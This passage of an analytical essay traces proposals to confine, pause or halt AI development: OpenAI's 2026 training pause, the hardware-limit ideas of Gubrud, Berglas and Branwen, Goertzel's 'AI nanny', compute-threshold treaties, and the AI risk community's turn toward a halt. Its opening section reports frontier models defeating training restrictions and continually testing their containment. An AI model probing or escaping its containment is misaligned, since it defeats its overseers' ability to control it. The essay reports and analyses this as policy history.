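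During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but admitted that it could not yet make such arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The pause ended on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reported later that month that OpenAI's frontier models would no longer have internet access during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that by November its strongest models were continually testing the containment, and that a central system could stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

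OpenAI's pause showed that one company can halt its most advanced work for 11 days without waiting for its rivals. The pause was a small exception to Tegmark's rule, and much shorter than the six months he wanted from every laboratory. OpenAI also set its own conditions for resuming and decided when it had met them.

Both sides of the old argument can cite these events. Vinge and Yampolskiy expected a superintelligence to escape, but OpenAI's restrictions failed against systems well short of that, which is a bad sign for anyone hoping to confine something smarter. However, the company discovered the September failure, stopped the run and tightened its controls, which is how a first line of defense is supposed to work while failures are still small.

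OpenAI has brought confinement back only for the research stage. Before a model goes to staff or the public, the company relies increasingly on tests of its behavior, monitoring and protection against misuse. Chalmers also wanted to lower the barriers in stages, but he assumed developers could take as long as they needed to decide whether a system was safe. OpenAI has to make that decision while competing for customers who want AI that can browse the web and run code.

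## What became of the early proposals for hardware limits and arms control?

Confinement restrains only the laboratory that chooses it. Several early advocates sought ways to restrain every developer at once, such as arms control, limits on computer chips, international inspectors, or a machine that would police all the others. Their proposals were much more specific than Joy's, though far less famous.

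### Mark Gubrud's arms race

Mark Gubrud came to AGI through military strategy. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud (1997) worried mainly about the molecular assemblers that Joy would warn about three years later, but he thought AI could cause much the same crisis without them. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can acquire general knowledge and reason with it. They did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious, as long as they could be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind.

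Gubrud argued that people had always limited the speed of arms races. Engineers got tired, made mistakes and went home, even if they believed the enemy was evil, and soldiers resisted being herded into senseless wars. A fully automated war machine would remove these limits and could build more of its own factories, so arsenals would grow by doubling. If two rivals doubled their forces at the same rate, one that started a doubling period late would be outnumbered two to one for as long as the race lasted. With assemblers that copied themselves every 15 minutes, a 15-minute delay could put a country that far behind. Ordinary automated factories would be slower, but each side would still be under pressure to start first. Once the two forces were intermingled in space and at sea, each would also gain by shooting first.

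He wanted states to limit their weapons and let one another verify the limits, but he did not propose a ban on AGI research. He granted that a ban on using assemblers to make weapons sounded unverifiable. But he argued that the real danger was huge stockpiles, and that countries could show they were not building any by opening their territory to monitoring. He also wanted a treaty against weapons in orbit, agreed rules for dividing the resources of space and the oceans, complete nuclear disarmament and, eventually, "a single global regime" for security. He thought all this would be far easier to arrange before a race began. He added that arms control unfortunately has no natural supporters except a public frightened of war, and the public was not frightened of war in 1997.

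Gubrud's plan does not address what later advocates see as the main danger. It limits weapons, so a company could build an uncontrollable AGI without breaking any of his treaties. He did mention the fear that machines would escape human control, but his only answer was that a united world would have a better chance of surviving if they did.

Gubrud's phrase "artificial general intelligence" became famous before he was widely credited with it. In about 2002, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it to Ben Goertzel as a book title. A few years later, someone told Goertzel that Gubrud had used the term first, and Goertzel gave him the credit in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Wider recognition came only in October 2025, when Steven Levy profiled Gubrud in *Wired* as the man who invented AGI. Companies now use his term for the goal of a race of the kind he was warning against, but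 there is little sign that anyone has also credited him with the plan for preventing it.

### Starving AI of chips

Anthony Berglas thought governments should control computers because they could not control ideas. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* (2008), he estimated that the genetic difference in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees might amount to as little as 0.01 megabytes. If such a small change could turn an ape's mind into a person's, a few clever insights might suddenly produce an intelligent program, and a small team anywhere in the world might have them. But nobody can make advanced chips in a garage, because they require large investments, many kinds of specialist and extremely precise machinery.

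Berglas proposed a moratorium on faster chips, citing nuclear fuel as a precedent. An atomic bomb is relatively easy to build once someone has enough plutonium or enriched uranium, but the fuel is very hard to make, and he thought this was why people were still alive. He feared that existing computers were already almost powerful enough for AI, so ideally governments would also destroy those and return to processors of about 10 megahertz with one megabyte of memory. Desktop computers had roughly that much power in 1990, and he considered it enough for nearly every useful application except games with elaborate graphics. He claimed only that these limits might delay annihilation "by a few decades or centuries". The delay would also give researchers more time to try to make AI friendly, though he expected them to fail.

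Berglas was right that AI would depend on scarce hardware, but he badly underestimated how much it would need. He guessed that a machine ten thousand times faster than a desktop computer of the time would be at least as powerful as a brain. A single AI chip now exceeds that, and the leading developers train their models on tens of thousands of them. A much looser limit would therefore have been enough to slow them down. His limit would have ended modern weather forecasting and much medical research, which he didn't mention, and it made the whole idea easy to dismiss. Similar proposals still appear on the fringes. *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that 64 kilobytes of storage would certainly be safe and two megabytes very probably would be.

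Berglas himself later told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer thought anyone could effectively restrict hardware or prevent AGI in any other way. They recorded this in a footnote to their survey but gave no reason. His timing was unlucky, because in those same years researchers were finding that neural networks worked far better when trained on powerful graphics chips, which made AI more dependent on the hardware he had wanted to control.

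Branwen (2012) had the same idea in *Slowing Moore's Law* before finding Berglas's paper. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Branwen had a narrower interest in slowing it than Berglas did. Some futurists expected the first human-level machine to be a brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a human brain, which would probably need much more computing power than a well-designed program. Slower chips would delay emulation and make a designed AGI more likely to come first. Branwen declined to argue that anyone should do this, since slower economic growth also kills people. He asked only whether it was possible, so he was more an analyst of hardware limits than an advocate.

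Branwen argued that states could limit hardware because so few factories make advanced chips. Twenty manufacturers had been able to produce one older generation of chips, but only five could produce the newest. Intel expected to spend more than $10 billion on a single plant. Accidents showed how easily production could be disrupted. In December 2010, a voltage dip of about 0.07 seconds at a Toshiba memory plant cut the plant's output for the quarter by a fifth and the world's by 7.5 percent. The next year, floods in Thailand hit factories that made a quarter of the world's hard drives, and Branwen calculated that they had delayed the fall in prices by two years.

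He argued that terrorists could not exploit this weakness for long, because companies would guard their plants better and rebuild. Governments, however, could regulate the plants, and would find it hard to overlook a secret one that used tens of megawatts. He compared the task with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. By his count only eight countries had the bomb, though experts had once thought its spread inevitable. He thought cutting-edge chips were easier to suppress than a crude bomb because they were much harder to make.

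He was gloomier about politics. He was almost certain that no country would ever bomb chip factories to delay AGI, since the United States had not attacked the Soviet nuclear program when it had a much better case. He also thought China was unlikely to join an agreement, because its government depended on economic growth, saw international agreements as tools of a system biased against it, and felt entitled to do whatever the West had done while developing.

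Nobody is close to emulating a human brain, so the question that led Branwen to study chip factories is no longer urgent. Chipmaking has become even more concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features.

### Inspectors and a nanny

James Hughes, the sociologist whose objections Sotala and Yampolskiy used against bans, did not favor unregulated AI. He had set out the choice between relinquishment and regulation in a 2001 paper, and in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007) he agreed with Joy that the dangers were real. But he rejected Joy's remedy of relinquishment, repeating his objection that governments do not give up technologies with valuable peaceful uses. He added that researchers need to work with dangerous technologies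 to develop defenses against people who ignore a ban, and that the same technologies might avert natural dangers such as new diseases and asteroids.

Hughes wanted global agencies with the power to inspect laboratories and companies, backed by penalties from economic sanctions up to military force. He knew that weaker systems had worked badly. The United States and Russia had refused "anytime, anywhere" inspections of their nuclear sites. In 2001 the United States also rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, though Hughes wrote incorrectly that it had left the convention. He insisted that governments create the agencies before a disaster forced them to, whereas Goertzel had thought regulation might have to wait for an "AGI Sputnik". Hughes also pointed to a rare agreement between Joy and Kurzweil, who in 2005 jointly condemned the online publication of the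 1918 influenza virus's genome. Their position was an example of the narrow relinquishment Kurzweil said he could accept.

Hughes, like Joy and many others at the time, did not foresee the huge data centers that the most capable AI systems now need. He wrote that the idea of a "facility" was "completely irrelevant" to AI research, so any surveillance would have to cover the world's computer networks. He suggested that the organizations that fight computer viruses could also watch for machines with wills of their own. That same year, he called for detectors and countermeasures against such machines in a talk published by IEET, the think tank he ran. These defenses might still help against a program that escapes and copies itself.

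Ben Goertzel made a stranger proposal, to give the inspector's job to an AGI. He raised the idea in a magazine article, *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011), and developed it in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), a contribution to the academic debate that Chalmers had started. The nanny would be only mildly smarter than people but able to conduct surveillance worldwide. It would hold off superintelligence forever or until people understood how to create it safely. According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Nanny AI*, its designers would program it, among other things, to let people reinterpret its goals, to block any technology that might hinder it, and to hand over control to another AI at a set time.

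Rival governments would not need to trust one another's inspectors if they had the nanny, but everyone would have to trust the nanny itself. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that making a nanny safe would require solving most or all of the problems of making any AGI friendly. If so, its designers would first have to finish the work that the delay was meant to give them time for. Goertzel acknowledged that a nanny would be risky but thought it might be a necessary evil.

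Goertzel opposed a pause in 2023, although the nanny papers might suggest he would have welcomed one. In *Don't Shut Down AI Development*, Goertzel (2023) argued that developers should open up their work instead, and that the Future of Life Institute paid too much attention to AI's risks and too little to its benefits. He later gave an interview to the podcast The Trajectory, released as *Regulating AGI May Do More Harm Than Good*. These views are easier to reconcile than they look, because a nanny can delay superintelligence only after someone has built an AGI, which Goertzel has spent his career trying to do. A pause would therefore have delayed the nanny too.

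### Limits on computing today

The American export controls on chips come closest to what Branwen described. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Stratechery's *China Chips and Moore's Law* identifies the main targets of the new rules as the H800 and A800, chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier ones. The controls show that a government can exert control through the chip industry, but their purpose is to keep a rival behind, and American companies may buy as many chips as they can afford. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, in return for a share of the revenue, a deal that would make little sense if the aim were to slow AI down.

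Lawmakers have also begun to define advanced AI by the computation used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both use such thresholds, but a developer who crosses one takes on legal duties and may continue. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed national and international limits on computation that nobody could exceed, with security features in the hardware itself to verify them.

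The most detailed plan of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had by then turned from research on safe AGI to campaigning for a halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. The restrictions would end once researchers had solved the safety problems, so the plan is for a pause, although it might last decades.

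| FLOP used in training | Source of the rule | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Scher and colleagues | No restriction |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | Developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training |
| Over 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | Prohibited |
| Over 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | The law presumes "systemic risk"; developers must assess and reduce it |
| Over 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | Developers must make safety disclosures; large ones must publish a safety framework |

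The proposed limit is low. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would forbid anyone to train another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models. The limit is deliberately cautious because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

Verification depends on finding the chips. Governments would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and would track new ones from the few factories that make them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025). At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips, much as Barrat wanted for his inspection agency.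 Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some visits.

The limit is as low as 16 H100s because a cluster of that size would take a long time to train a large model. In training, an H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so 16 of them perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone evading the limit could link several small clusters, but would need a great many to train anything like a leading model, and each one would raise the risk of discovery.

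This plan closes the gap in Gubrud's by applying to the making of the AI, whatever its purpose, so a civilian company would have to obey it just as an army would. It also uses Berglas and Branwen's argument that chips are expensive, specialized and hard to make in secret. Yet Scher and colleagues don't discuss Gubrud, Berglas, Branwen or Hughes when presenting the plan. They may well have reached similar conclusions independently, as Branwen had after Berglas, because anyone who studies the chip industry soon notices how few factories there are. But the idea was already known at their institute, where Kaj Sotala was working when he and Yampolskiy cited both Berglas and Branwen and rejected their approach.

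### Does cheaper computing defeat the limits?

Cheaper chips are the lesser problem for compute limits, though critics often object that they will soon make any limit useless. The treaty caps the number of operations a developer may use, however fast the chips are. Its limit of 16 H100s also refers to computing power, so a chip twice as fast would count as two. Better chips would make a secret cluster smaller and easier to hide, but they would have to come from a factory that inspectors were already watching.

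Better algorithms are a much more serious problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if a dangerous system would take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, developers could build it within the 10²⁴ limit in a little over six years. After about ten and a half years, they could build it with 10²² FLOP, an amount inspectors would not monitor. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' worth of progress at the usual rate.

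The objection therefore holds for a treaty that limits only computation. Such a treaty might last several years, far less than the decades its supporters want. Hughes was wrong to say that facilities don't matter to AI research, but he will eventually be right if methods keep improving at this rate.

Scher and colleagues accept this and so propose restricting research as well. Governments would prohibit work on more efficient training methods and on other routes to superintelligence, while allowing narrow applications such as self-driving cars. If this slowed the improvement in algorithms to a third of its present rate, the six years in the example would become nearly nineteen. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their proposal also brings back limits on the pursuit of knowledge, the part of Joy's proposal that his critics liked least, though for a much smaller field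 than any he had in mind.

Inspectors would find research harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues rely on the small number of people able to do it, probably thousands or tens of thousands, whom governments could interview and encourage to report violations. That plan was reasonable while people did all the research, but AI systems now do a growing share of it at the leading laboratories, and governments can't use them as informants in the same way. Scher and colleagues foresaw part of this difficulty. They warned that once AI can do much of the work of improving AI, governments will have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would require much more intrusive inspection.

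Scher and colleagues also considered whether it was too risky to let AI chips exist at all. A country that abandoned the treaty could use its chips immediately and might build a superintelligence before anyone could stop it. If governments had dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Dismantling them would be close to Berglas's proposal to destroy existing processors, except that it would spare ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues decided against it because they wanted people to keep the AI they already have.

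## Did the AI risk community change its mind, and did it credit the earlier advocates?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which drafted the treaty, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, with nearly the opposite aim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, wanted to build superhuman AI as fast as possible because he assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. By about 2003 he had given up that assumption, and the institute wanted to build a "Friendly AI" whose benevolent goals would survive however often it rewrote itself. A loose community formed around the problem, including Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford, the forum LessWrong and, later, many effective altruists. Most of them shared Joy's fear of intelligent machines, but until about 2022 very few wanted anyone to stop developing them.

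### Why the community rejected a halt

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky gave relinquishment its own section, with a minus sign beside the heading. In a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, he sorted ways of reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent and money, a majoritarian strategy needs most voters or legislators to agree, and a unanimous strategy fails if even one small group refuses. He thought that speeding up a good technology was usually a local task and slowing down a bad one a majoritarian task, but that halting a technology tended to require unanimity, which made it impossible.

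He thought this was especially true of AI because the first superintelligence might determine everyone's future by itself. If people keep dealing cards from a deck, he wrote, they will eventually deal the ace of clubs. He also argued that raising a hundred million dollars is hard but far easier than changing global politics, which takes decades and usually fails. He thought a small group would do better to solve the technical problem before anyone built an unsafe system.

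Two years later, the institute responded to Joy by name in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010). The paper argued that well-designed AI could bring benefits as enormous as its dangers, such as the eradication of diseases. These benefits, together with the competitive advantage AI would give, would make a restrictive global treaty difficult to enforce. The paper covered this in three sentences and then explained Friendly AI.

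Yudkowsky's case against a halt depends on how many groups could build a superintelligence. In 2010 he and his colleagues suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that required new insight, not just faster chips. If so, any clever team might succeed, and a ban would need everyone to obey it. But if developers need tens of thousands of scarce chips, the few governments that control the supply can enforce a ban on everyone else. This is what Yudkowsky called a majoritarian strategy, which he considered difficult but sometimes workable. Berglas proposed controlling chips in the same year as Yudkowsky's chapter.

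In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed that if scientific and technological work does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could give them. *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the idea to several of his publications, including an essay from 2009. The conjecture does not imply that AGI is inevitable, though it can sound that way, because it excludes the case in which research stops, which is what some advocates want. Bostrom also did not accept the common argument that cutting funds for a dangerous field is futile because somebody, somewhere, will pursue it anyway. Even if a technology is bound to arrive, people may be able to influence when it arrives and what arrives before it.

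Others dismissed Joy with less thought. He had so little standing in this community that even someone who agreed with him did not think him worth discussing. In a forum discussion around 2012, this person called broad relinquishment the natural way to deal with existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). They suggested that governments slow the growth of whole industries, and pointed out that many economies were already stagnating without anyone trying. Another participant replied that most governments were doing their best to end the stagnation, so the plan would require immense political power. The person defending relinquishment had asked for serious work on the subject and could think only of McKibben's book. They then remembered Joy's essay, but thought it "small potatoes".

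### Differential progress as the alternative

The community chose differential progress over a halt. Bostrom's version called for slowing dangerous technologies as well as speeding up protective ones. In 2008 Yudkowsky similarly advised readers to ask which technologies should come first instead of whether to develop a given technology.

Yudkowsky applied this to two of the technologies that Joy had wanted to restrict. He wanted Friendly AI to come before nanotechnology because it would help people deal with nanotechnology's dangers, while nanotechnology would produce enormous computers that made AI easier to build but no friendlier. He also considered making people more intelligent before anyone built a superintelligence, but expected this to take too long. Brain research would be slow, regulators might forbid the experiments, and even a genius needs years to learn a field.

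Bostrom also tentatively thought that slower progress in computer hardware would be safer, and someone who campaigned for a pause in 2014 would have been following Bostrom's principle. But members of the AI risk community rarely tried to slow down anyone else's work on AI. They funded safety research and tried not to speed up AI themselves.

### Grace's case for slowing down

Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) challenged this habit three months before the pause letter. Grace, who led the research group AI Impacts, made fun of people who would try to design a godlike machine of perfect goodness but thought it delusional to try to coordinate large numbers of people. She thought the first guess should be that slowing AI was "probably" right, though she didn't claim it would be easy. She also thought the community should not hold political plans to a harsher standard than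 technical ones.

Her first argument was that people often restrain valuable technologies. American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures have avoided human cloning without an explicit agreement. A scientist in China who edited babies' genes went to prison. These examples are good evidence that commercial or military value does not make a technology unstoppable. They are weaker evidence about AGI because most concern a particular product or procedure, whereas Sotala and Yampolskiy had claimed only that a society could not permanently give up a general, multi-use technology.

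Her argument about arms races is more original. Suppose that a side loses one unit by building a weapon, but takes ten units from its rival if it builds alone. Each side then does better by building, whatever the other does. Now suppose the weapon is an AI that destroys everyone, and each side loses ten units when that happens. Neither side has any reason to build it, even if its rival does. A third game falls between these two, with building leading to destruction half the time.

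| Game | One side's payoff if it builds alone | If both build | If only its rival builds | If neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 9 | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| Certain destruction | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |
| Even chance of destruction | −1 | −6 | −10 | 0 |

In the last game, each side should copy the other. If the rival builds, building loses less (−6 instead of −10), but if the rival refrains, refraining is better (0 instead of −1). With these payoffs, building is always better if the chance of destruction is below 45 percent, and never better if it is above 90 percent.

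The median machine-learning researcher in the surveys Grace cited put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5 to 10 percent, which seems to favor racing under the payoffs she used. She had made up those payoffs, and they treat extinction as no worse than losing everything to a rival. If extinction is ten times worse, the lower threshold falls from 45 percent to about 8 percent. A country that accepts the researchers' estimate might then prefer to refrain, provided it is confident that its rival is refraining too. This makes a treaty more plausible, but it would still depend on inspection, and the argument would not restrain a government that thinks the risk is negligible.

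Grace built a more complicated model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one version, failing to make AI safe has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the rival puts all its effort into speed, and safety research is half as useful to the rival as to the side that does it. That side's best choice is still to put all its effort into safety and give up any chance of finishing first, because losing to a rival that uses some of its safety research is better than winning with a system nobody has made safe. Grace admitted that the models were probably not very good. They show that "the other side will build it anyway" is not by itself a sufficient reason to race, though many in the community had treated it as one.

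She also thought a delay of a year or two could be valuable. Eight billion people would have another year to learn something, international relations might improve, and the public might demand a longer delay. As a precedent, she pointed to February 2020, when many people changed their minds as Covid spread.

### Yudkowsky and his institute change course

In June 2022, Yudkowsky still opposed relying on a halt. He wrote that people could not simply decide not to build AGI because "GPUs are everywhere", referring to the graphics chips used to train AI. He predicted that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. He argued that restraint by the leading developers would only delay the disaster unless progress in both hardware and software halted worldwide.

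Nine months later, in an essay for TIME on 29 March 2023, Yudkowsky asked for something close to that. He wrote that he had not signed the pause letter because its demands were too modest. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Authorities would shut down the big clusters of chips, track every chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he wanted the others to be willing to destroy it from the air. He said this was necessary but did not say it was likely, and Branwen had been almost certain that no country would ever bomb a chip factory to delay AGI.

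He had therefore changed his mind less about what a successful halt required than about whether to ask for one. In 2022 he had mentioned a worldwide halt as the exception that would defeat his argument, and in 2023 he demanded one.

The institute followed in January 2024, announcing that its first priority was now to get the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. It had admitted in 2020 that its main line of technical research had largely failed. Yudkowsky and the institute's president, Nate Soares, made the case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), arguing that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, whichever country or company made it. They suggested that nobody should be allowed to keep more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring,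 half the allowance in the institute's draft treaty. They also wanted to outlaw publishing research on more powerful AI methods.

### Which premises changed?

The failure of the technical plan seems to have mattered most. In 2008 Yudkowsky compared a difficult political campaign with a difficult research project and chose the research. By 2022 he thought the research was nowhere near success, so a halt could be the better choice even if it remained difficult.

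The expected time until AGI also shrank. The 2010 paper said nobody could confidently predict or rule out AI within a few decades. By 2023 many people in the field expected AGI within years. Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that political movements need decades, so shorter forecasts should have made him even more pessimistic about a halt. But in the TIME essay he guessed that making superhuman AI safe might take at least thirty years. If that is right, research cannot succeed without a delay, even if a delay is unlikely. He now also hopes that people could use the time to make themselves more intelligent. He had thought this route too slow in 2008, but its slowness matters much less if nobody is building AI in the meantime.

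Public opinion turned out to be more favorable than the community had assumed. Grace said she had never had trouble discussing the danger with strangers, including a makeup artist and a taxi driver. She suspected that the most stubborn skeptics were intellectuals who already knew people in the AI risk community. Her evidence is anecdotal, but polls taken after GPT-4's release were consistent with it. By then people could talk to an AI system themselves and no longer had to follow an argument about hypothetical machines.

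The role of hardware changed too, since the most powerful AI now depended on scarce chips. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposed a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on training, a thousand times the limit in the institute's draft treaty, and another cap on how fast a finished system could run. The chips themselves could help enforce the caps, an option Yudkowsky did not have in mind when he called a halt impossible. They could be designed to connect only to approved chips, or to stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their permission. Their response times could also show roughly where they were. If a chip answers a coded message within a thousandth of a second, it must be within about 150 kilometers of the sender, because nothing travels faster than light.

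Several old premises did not change, including that AI would offer huge benefits and that rivals would be tempted to cheat. Aguirre conceded much of what the institute had said about competition in 2010 when he proposed that the United States pause first but be ready to lift the pause if other countries did not follow.

Most of the community also still wants superintelligence eventually. In January 2024, an effective altruist posting as H.F. asked on the movement's forum why people could not accept ordinary human life, with no AGI and no radical life extension, for the next 10,000 years. H.F. reported that most effective altruists disliked this future and that even Yudkowsky would not say that nobody should ever develop AGI. On this point the community is still closer to Kurzweil than to McKibben, because it wants a long delay so that people can build superintelligence safely.

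### The case of those who still prefer not to halt

But after discussing the post with others, H.F. soon added a note saying that a permanent halt was no longer realistic and that even a long pause might not be feasible.

Some people who take the danger seriously think a pause could make it worse. If developers stop training larger models while chips keep improving, whoever resumes first can make a sudden leap, leaving people less time to notice problems and react. Steady progress also lets researchers study systems that resemble the dangerous ones. On this view, a pause is most useful just before AI becomes dangerous, and an early one wastes the opportunity. The argument is persuasive against a short pause in training alone. It is weaker against a treaty that also limits chips and research, though such a treaty is much harder to get.

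Delay has its own risks, because AI might help prevent other disasters. Nick Beckstead, a researcher in the community, argued in 2015 that developing advanced AI sooner could reduce the total risk to humanity. If nuclear war, engineered plagues and other disasters carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, and AI would remove it, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk. The delay reduces the total risk only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than that. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10 percent or higher could easily expect such a reduction, but for someone who puts it at one percent, the delay would have to remove virtually all of it. People would also die because of the delay if AI would have cured their diseases sooner, as More had argued against Joy.

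Another objection was political. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes predicted that a campaign for regulation would fail, because everyone likes technologies that create jobs and cure diseases, and that it would make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies. Grace answered that many AI researchers shared the worry and did not want to destroy the world. She added that nobody has a right to endanger everyone else, so asking researchers to be careful is not a betrayal. Byrnes was right that the industry would fight regulation, but the laboratories have kept employing safety researchers since the pause letter.

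Others would rather build AI carefully than leave it to less careful people. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) begins with Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, telling Yudkowsky that he and Dario Amodei often thought MIRI's strategy was bad. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic. Grace was skeptical of building AI for this reason. She argued that if a superhuman AI will not have acceptable values, the good intentions of the people who switch it on make little difference. Her argument is convincing if the alignment problem is nearly hopeless, but not if care and money can solve it.

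### Whom do the newer works credit?

The institute named Joy when it was rejecting his remedy. Two long arguments for restraint that came later do not name him at all.

| Work | View of a halt | Early advocates named | Other forebears named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2010 | Hard to enforce; build Friendly AI instead | Joy | Good, Vinge, Kurzweil, Omohundro, Bostrom |
| Grace, 2022 | Slowing down is probably right and deserves serious thought | None | Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the physicist Leo Szilard, the Asilomar scientists |
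| Aguirre, 2025 | Prohibit AGI and superintelligence until people can build them safely | Yampolskiy | Turing, Hawking, Omohundro, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Russell |

Grace names none of six early writers (Joy, de Garis, Barrat, Gubrud, Berglas and Yampolskiy), and Aguirre names only Yampolskiy, for his 2024 book, not for his earlier work on confinement. Two works are a small sample, and the count leaves out the TIME essay, the 2025 book and PauseAI's website. PauseAI's published list of experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe includes Yampolskiy. The notes to the pause letter mostly cite recent work, including books by Bostrom, Russell and Tegmark.

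The lack of credit doesn't prove that the earlier advocates had no influence. Aguirre compares AI chips to enriched uranium, as Berglas did in 2008. He warns that a race to AGI could provoke a war between great powers, as Gubrud did in 1997, and he wants an agency like the one Barrat proposed. He may have absorbed some of these ideas indirectly or thought of them himself. A writer trying to persuade governments in 2025 also has good reason to quote Turing and a Nobel laureate like Hinton rather than Berglas, who wanted to return everyone's processors to 1990 levels.

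Influence is easier to trace among the recent campaigners. Grace thanked Aguirre and Jaan Tallinn, both co-founders of the institute behind the pause letter, for discussion or encouragement.

No one in the community appears to have said outright that it dismissed the early advocates too quickly. Grace came close when she called the neglect of slowing down an error, but she meant neglect of the option, not of the people who had recommended it. Wei Dai (2025) went further in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, arguing that the institute's plan, which he had opposed since 2004, was bad even on the evidence available then. He argued that a small team working quickly and in secret could not have trusted its own proof that an AI was safe, since cryptographers have published systems supposedly proven secure and discovered years later that they were not. He thought humanity was lucky that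 the institute had not come closer to succeeding. Dai had once suggested a form of restriction himself, which was to try to delay all significant AI work while biotechnology produced more geniuses to solve the problem.

One person who replied to Dai defended the institute by arguing that its attempt to build an AI had probably not sped up anyone else. Its publicity might have, however. Dai had cited an account in which Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, first heard of AGI in a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000. If that account is right, the community's early enthusiasm helped start one of the companies it now wants governments to restrain.

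Yudkowsky wrote in his TIME essay that, according to friends, people outside the AI industry responded to first hearing about the danger by saying "maybe we should not build AGI, then". He called this saner than any reaction he had heard in twenty years of trying to get the industry to take the problem seriously. Joy had reacted in much the same way in 2000, and Yudkowsky's own institute had cited him for it.

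## Which early positions do mainstream figures now share, and which remain marginal?

By late 2026, AI company leaders had accepted more of the early advocates' case than almost anyone expected in 2014, but they have not decided against building AGI.

| Early position | An early holder | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI could wipe people out | Joy | Widely shared, even by the heads of leading laboratories |
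| Inspectors should work inside companies | Joy | Anthropic and OpenAI agree |
| Slowing AI down would gain time for safety research | Berglas | Laboratory heads agree, provided their rivals slow down too |
| Governments should be able to ban dangerous research temporarily | Wilson | For superintelligence, Hinton, Bengio and some members of Congress want a ban now; laboratory heads do not |
| Nobody should build AGI, ever | McKibben | Marginal |
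| People should stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge | Joy | Marginal for AI, though some biologists have given up a project |

### The risk of extinction

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and lists that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it, though none of them had signed the pause letter. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed too. The statement proposed no remedy, so it could attract both people who wanted to ban AGI and people who wanted to build it before a less careful rival did.

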